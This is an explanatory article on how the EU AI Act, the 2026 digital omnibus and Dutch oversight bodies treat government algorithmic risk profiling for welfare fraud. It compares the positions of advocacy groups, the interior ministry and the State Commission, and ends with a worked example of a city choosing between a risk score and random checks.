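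This version would be high-risk because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. This is slightly less certain when a tax authority runs the model. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) argue that the Act seems to put tax-related AI in a lower risk class than other sensitive uses. Lawmakers excluded administrative work by tax authorities from the law enforcement category, but not from the benefits category. The same authority could therefore face strict duties for a model that checks childcare benefits and far fewer for one that picks tax returns to audit.

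Suppose the revised model flags a mother and the authority then suspends her benefit. Once all the rules apply, the authority must tell her that it uses a high-risk system. She can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She can also look up a summary of the impact assessment and complain to the market surveillance authority.

That is far more than parents got in the childcare benefits scandal, when many received no answer. But the Act doesn't entitle her to have the decision reversed, so she would still need to object or go to court under national law. She also probably couldn't demand an explanation if the authority only selected her for a check and found nothing wrong, because Article 86 requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

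An explanation might not reveal discrimination either. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But to prove discrimination, the mother would need to know how the model treated other parents. The AP's test with pairs of fictitious applicants could show this, but a letter about her own file probably couldn't. An equality body could investigate on her behalf, because Article 77 lets such bodies obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority.

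### What applies now, and what the omnibus delayed

The mother could not rely on most of these rules today. In July 2026 the EU adopted the digital omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. These are the dates for a public benefits model as of December 2026:

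| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and crime prediction | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test any AI system for bias | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Registration, complaints and explanations | Since 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Risk management, data quality, human oversight, notice to affected people and impact assessments | From 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
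| Deadline for public-sector systems already in use on 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not apply in practice from its official start date, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not take effect until December 2027. The omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. Only the bans still apply to exempt systems. A tax authority could therefore argue that it does not yet owe the mother an explanation under the Act. A court might disagree, but for now she would be safer relying on data protection law, which gives her a right to information about automated decisions. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have a limited effect alongside that older right, even in the long run.

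The delay also means that more systems count as old. Under the original timetable, a public body that introduced a benefits model in January 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it has until August 2030, provided it doesn't substantially redesign the model.

Not every change favours the authorities. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. The omnibus extended this permission to deployers and the makers of other AI systems, under strict conditions. This could solve one of the problems auditors face, though it doesn't oblige anyone to test for bias. Impact assessments became easier, since deployers may reuse parts of the assessment they already make under data protection law. The omnibus also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took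 effect on 2 December 2026 and are unrelated to profiling.

### The case for regulating by risk

There are good reasons not to ban everything that Bits of Freedom distrusts. The same technique can be harmful in one setting and reasonable in another. A ban on all scoring would stop a welfare office from scoring people on their origin, but it would also stop a lender from scoring borrowers on relevant financial data. The duties for high-risk systems would also force public bodies to record how their models work and test them for bias, which would produce evidence that courts and journalists have often lacked. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who represents small technology companies, told Context in 2023 that the Act might increase trust in AI, but that compliance costs could leave the market to large foreign firms.

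This argument depends on the duties applying, but the omnibus has postponed most of them. The bans took effect much earlier, but a year later the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

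## Should government profiling be supervised or stopped?

In 2023 Benaissa was mainly asking for better supervision. The AP had just taken on coordinating the oversight of algorithms, and had asked Bits of Freedom about its concerns. In her signed paper for Bits of Freedom, she asked for a supervisor that citizens could approach with questions, complaints and concerns. She wanted it to force organisations to explain their algorithms, because people who suspect something is wrong often can't prove it. She also wanted it to actively look for violations and to fine organisations that couldn't demonstrate they were obeying the law. On that wording, a city could be fined for having no evidence that its system was lawful, even if nobody had found a victim.

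The AP's new algorithm department fell well short of this, she wrote. Citizens had no access to it, and because it only coordinated and had no additional powers, she didn't regard it as a real algorithm supervisor. She was right about the department, but the AP itself can investigate public bodies and fine them under privacy law, as it had already done with the tax authority.

Her paper also called for the AI Act to ban applications that seriously threaten human rights. So even in 2023 she didn't think supervision was enough for every system.

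### Who supervises now?

*Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), the interior ministry's letter to parliament of 12 June 2026, lists the AP, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and various others as authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. They can obtain documents about high-risk systems, but a market surveillance authority handles enforcement and complaints. The Act also lets each country decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, so whether Benaissa gets the fines she wanted under the Act depends on Dutch law. The AP can already impose them under privacy law.

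The AP may not have the staff to do so often. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that it had too few people to do its job properly, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism. The government set up this commission partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. The AP does closely supervise the tax authority, including its risk models, under a five-year arrangement announced in April 2024. Benaissa asked for this kind of active oversight, but the arrangement covers only one organisation.

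The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. In February 2026, the justice inspectorate reported that the software contained errors, that some of the data were badly out of date, and that some variables could disadvantage people with a migration background. It concluded that anti-discrimination law prohibited the algorithm, and the service stopped using it at once. Supervision worked in the end, but the service had received warnings about discrimination in 2020 and had taken no concrete measures. If it used OxRec at the same rate throughout, it made about 200,000 more assessments after those warnings before the inspectorate intervened.

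Citizens can complain to the AP about how an office uses their data, but they often can't take a discrimination complaint to the Institute for Human Rights. Dutch equal treatment law mostly excludes decisions the state takes on its own authority, such as selecting someone for a check. It makes an exception for race in social security, so the Institute could hear dozens of cases from parents in the childcare benefits scandal. Under this exception, a migrant mother on welfare could complain that a risk score disadvantaged her because of her origin, but not because she was a woman. For most other complaints she would have to go to an administrative court, which the State Commission considers too expensive for many people. In March 2026 the interior minister announced work on a law to close this gap.

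Transparency has improved least. Public bodies can list their algorithms in a national register, but registration is often voluntary and they classify the risks themselves. On 26 March 2026, only 38 of the 1,392 registered algorithms were labelled high-risk AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2024 that agencies have an incentive to rate risks as minimal, because a higher rating brings stricter rules. Many municipalities have registered nothing, and much of what others have registered is mundane software, such as tools for processing email. The AP and Bits of Freedom both want registration to be compulsory. Bits of Freedom studied algorithms in the ten largest municipalities and found that they did not fully comply with European privacy law.

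### From unsafe algorithms to all profiling

Bits of Freedom's demands became stricter between 2025 and 2026. In its 2025 programme, set out in the unsigned article *Only social algorithms in the social domain*, it promised research on municipal algorithms and a campaign with citizens to make municipalities stop using "unsafe" ones. A municipality could have read this as permission to keep using a safe algorithm. Bits of Freedom also wanted welfare organisations to have a say in government data policy, since they know what problems people face.

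On 7 May 2026 the State Commission went further and called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit any further spread. A subcommittee chaired by Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam and Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University had examined the practice, according to UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the call as one for a temporary halt until safeguards were in place. The commission's own summary sets no such time limit, but it says that if the government continues profiling, it must show in advance that a system has no discriminatory effects and keep monitoring it.

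The commission was asked, among other things, whether the state should ban the use of ethnicity in fighting fraud. It found that the law already leaves very little room for using ethnicity this way, and then considered more broadly whether profiling suits a government that is supposed to prevent discrimination. It worried that several agencies can select the same people repeatedly. Each agency could be only a little unfair while the combined effect on one family is severe, and an audit of a single system would miss this. The commission also objected that agencies present profiling as a technical choice, so parliament rarely debates whether the state should treat people as risks without any concrete suspicion. Finally, it found that agencies often can't show that profiling works better than random checks.

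The commission acknowledged that stopping would greatly affect government agencies, NL Times reported. The commission repeated the call to stop in its final report, according to *State Commission*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

On 3 June 2026, about four weeks after the May report, Benaissa and Dallinga published "The government must stop using profiling algorithms" (translated). The title makes no exception for safe algorithms. The following month, in Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), Dallinga invited people who had experienced digital profiling to a workshop. They would map their experiences using text, fabric and drawings, and Bits of Freedom would collect the maps in an atlas to persuade the government to stop. In the invitation, Dallinga mostly wrote about "discriminating" algorithms and profiling (translated), a narrower target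 than that of the June title.

The two demands are nearly the same if nearly all government profiling discriminates, and Bits of Freedom comes close to saying that it does. Bits of Freedom was part of the working group that drafted a Dutch technical agreement on profiling algorithms. Most of the group thought a public body could, in theory, justify a profile that indirectly disadvantaged an ethnic group. Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and Controle Alt Delete, which campaigns against ethnic profiling, replied that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling. On their view, a government risk profile that selects migrants more often is unlawful, however well it predicts.

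Benaissa's latest explanation of the problem also suggests why fines might not be enough. On 3 December 2026 she told the journalist Erik Prins that algorithms discriminate "sometimes consciously, sometimes unconsciously" (translated; Prins, 2026, *Nadia Benaissa (Bits of Freedom): 'Algoritmes versterken vooroordelen'*). A fine can deter an office that knows it is taking a risk, but has less effect on one that doesn't know, unless the threat of a fine makes it start testing its algorithms.

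### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International made the most sweeping demand in June 2026, when *Automating Suspicion* called for a ban on risk profiling in policing, social security and migration. The ban would cover both rule-based and self-learning systems, however much a human was involved in the final decision. That would close two of the gaps in the AI Act's ban on predicting crime. Amnesty wants public bodies to stop using these systems now rather than wait for new legislation.

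The argument is partly scientific. Nobody has a reliable record of who has committed benefit fraud, so developers use substitutes, such as honest mistakes on application forms. They also train their models on whatever administrative data an agency has, and look for correlations without a theory of why a characteristic would lead to fraud. Amnesty concludes that such a model can't reliably predict what an individual will do, and that nobody can tell when it will fail.

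This argument is persuasive for fraud, which depends on intent, but less so for simple rule-breaking. An official can usually find out whether someone reported their income correctly, so a city could get reasonable data on how often people misreport it by checking a random sample. Even a long list of failures can't prove Amnesty's claim that these systems will inevitably discriminate.

Amnesty also argues that, even if the predictions were good, profiling would treat people who resemble past offenders as suspects because of what others did. A careful official can't undo this unequal treatment, because it happened when the system picked the file. Officials may also trust the computer too much.

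The ministry and Amnesty disagree most about whether being checked is itself a harm. People may never notice a check in which an official spends ten minutes comparing two figures, but selecting someone for a home visit like those in Rotterdam is hard to call harmless.

Amnesty also rejects the usual way of showing that profiling works, which is to compare its hit rate with that of random selection. It wants public bodies to prove that acting on the predictions achieves a social goal, such as reducing fraud, and doesn't just detect more cases. That is a sensible demand, but the hit rate still matters, because if two methods find the same number of violations, the one with the lower hit rate leads to more investigations of innocent people.

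### The case for keeping risk selection

Public agencies reply that they can't look at everything. The NPD, a network of Dutch public service providers, argued in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) that services can't be effective and efficient without automated selection, and that stopping it would put them at risk. The NPD asked for time to put safeguards in place and opposed extra rules for now because agencies still had many questions about the existing ones.

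The interior ministry largely agreed. It called these tools essential for organisations that handle very large numbers of files, because they direct scarce staff to the cases that need attention. It acknowledged that discrimination is an inherent risk, since their purpose is to treat some files differently from others. It promised parliament a separate response to the State Commission.

Both relied on advice that the AP gave in October 2024. European privacy law forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing, profiling included, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The AP advised that automated risk selection falls outside this ban if an office only uses it to decide whether to ask questions or gather information, and if any consequences follow only after a human has handled the file, as the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. An office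 then needs no specific law for it, but it must meet five conditions:

1. It investigates and addresses possible discrimination beforehand.
2. It tests for discrimination periodically.
3. Legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. The person can find out about the selection if a decision follows.

The ministry and the NPD had commissioned research on how well agencies meet these conditions. The agencies said that an official always examines a selected file before deciding, and many said that the selection doesn't influence how the official handles it. The ministry concluded that there was always meaningful human intervention in the practices studied. Interviews with the agencies themselves are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the NPD noted that the research wasn't representative. Some agencies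 were still working out which selection tools they used. An agency could test whether selection influences its officials by mixing randomly chosen files in with the flagged ones, without telling the officials which were which.

The research was less reassuring on the other conditions. Agencies had taken first steps towards testing for discrimination but didn't test systematically, and their decisions didn't mention that risk selection had played a role. Barbara Kathmann and Jesse Six Dijkstra had asked in a motion of February 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025), for letters to citizens to mention the selection and explain how to object or complain.

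The two MPs also drafted a bill that would require qualitative and quantitative tests of any algorithm the government uses to build a risk profile. An office might have to explain why each criterion is relevant, then measure whom the profile selects. The bill's explanatory text on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, accepts that risk profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable.

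In July 2026 the Dutch standards institute published methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), so agencies can no longer say that nobody has told them how to test. Bits of Freedom and the majority had disagreed over this technical agreement. The consultation draft set high standards, including an independent audit and conversations with the people affected about whether profiling was needed at all. The State Commission welcomed those standards but doubted that much existing government profiling could meet them.

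### One city, 500 checks

A hypothetical city has 5,000 welfare recipients and enough staff to check 500 of them a year. Officials want to give each recipient a risk score based on age, household, neighbourhood and past mistakes, and to check the 500 with the highest scores.

| Position | Can the city use the score? | What must it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry and NPD | Yes | Meet the AP's five conditions |
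| Kathmann and Six Dijkstra's bill | Yes | Pass a qualitative and quantitative test required by law |
| State Commission | No | Check people at random or check everyone; if it uses the score anyway, prove that it doesn't discriminate |
| Amnesty International | No, even if it is a simple points table and an official decides | Stop now, without waiting for a new law |

Benaissa's 2023 paper allowed for a score that the city could explain and show to be lawful, but the title of her 2026 article rules out any such score.

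The positions that permit profiling are stricter than they look. If the city sends investigators to people's homes, it may break the AP's fourth condition, because a home visit can itself be a significant effect. The fifth condition offers less protection. If the city investigates a woman because of her score and then clears her, no decision follows, so she might never learn that the score was the reason.

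The limits of a ban are less clear. Amnesty wants to ban estimates of how likely people are to break a rule. Suppose an employer's records show that a man earned €900 in a month for which he reported no income. The ban probably wouldn't stop the city from asking him about it, because the city would be responding to evidence about him. It probably would stop the city from combining the €900 with his age and neighbourhood in a score.

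Now suppose that 10% of the recipients have broken a rule. If the city draws 500 names by lot, it will find about 50 violations and check 450 people who broke no rule. A score that is 50% better than chance, as Rotterdam reported for its model, would find about 75 violations and lead to 425 checks of people who broke no rule. To find 75 violations by lot, the city would need 750 checks and 50% more staff. The agencies are therefore right that profiling makes checks more efficient, but the benefit in this example is 25 extra violations found a year.

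The score also changes who bears the burden of checks. With a lottery, everyone has a one in ten chance of a check each year, so the chance of being picked three years running is one in a thousand. With the score, a person whose age, household and neighbourhood stay the same could be near the top of the list every year. The State Commission worries about this repetition and therefore considers random checks fairer and more transparent.

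Random checks also provide information that the score can't. From 500 checks, the city could estimate its overall violation rate to within about three percentage points. Without any random checks, it couldn't know whether the score was better than random selection, so a city that wants to justify profiling needs them too. Even then, it would struggle to compare groups. If only 100 of the 500 people belonged to a particular minority, the margin of error for that group would be about six points, too wide to tell a 10% violation rate from a 15% one. A small city could measure how often its score selects people from each group, but it might never have enough data to show that the differences were justified.

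The State Commission's other alternative is to check everyone. That makes no sense for home visits, but it could work for a light check, such as comparing all 5,000 reported incomes with payroll records. Even a light check would mean processing data on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

Carolus Grütters proposed a compromise to the State Commission in December 2025. The law would require random samples unless an agency could show that they were impossible and that its own selection didn't discriminate. The city would have to prove both before using its score. It probably couldn't show that random samples were impossible, since it does 500 checks a year and its staff can draw names from a list.
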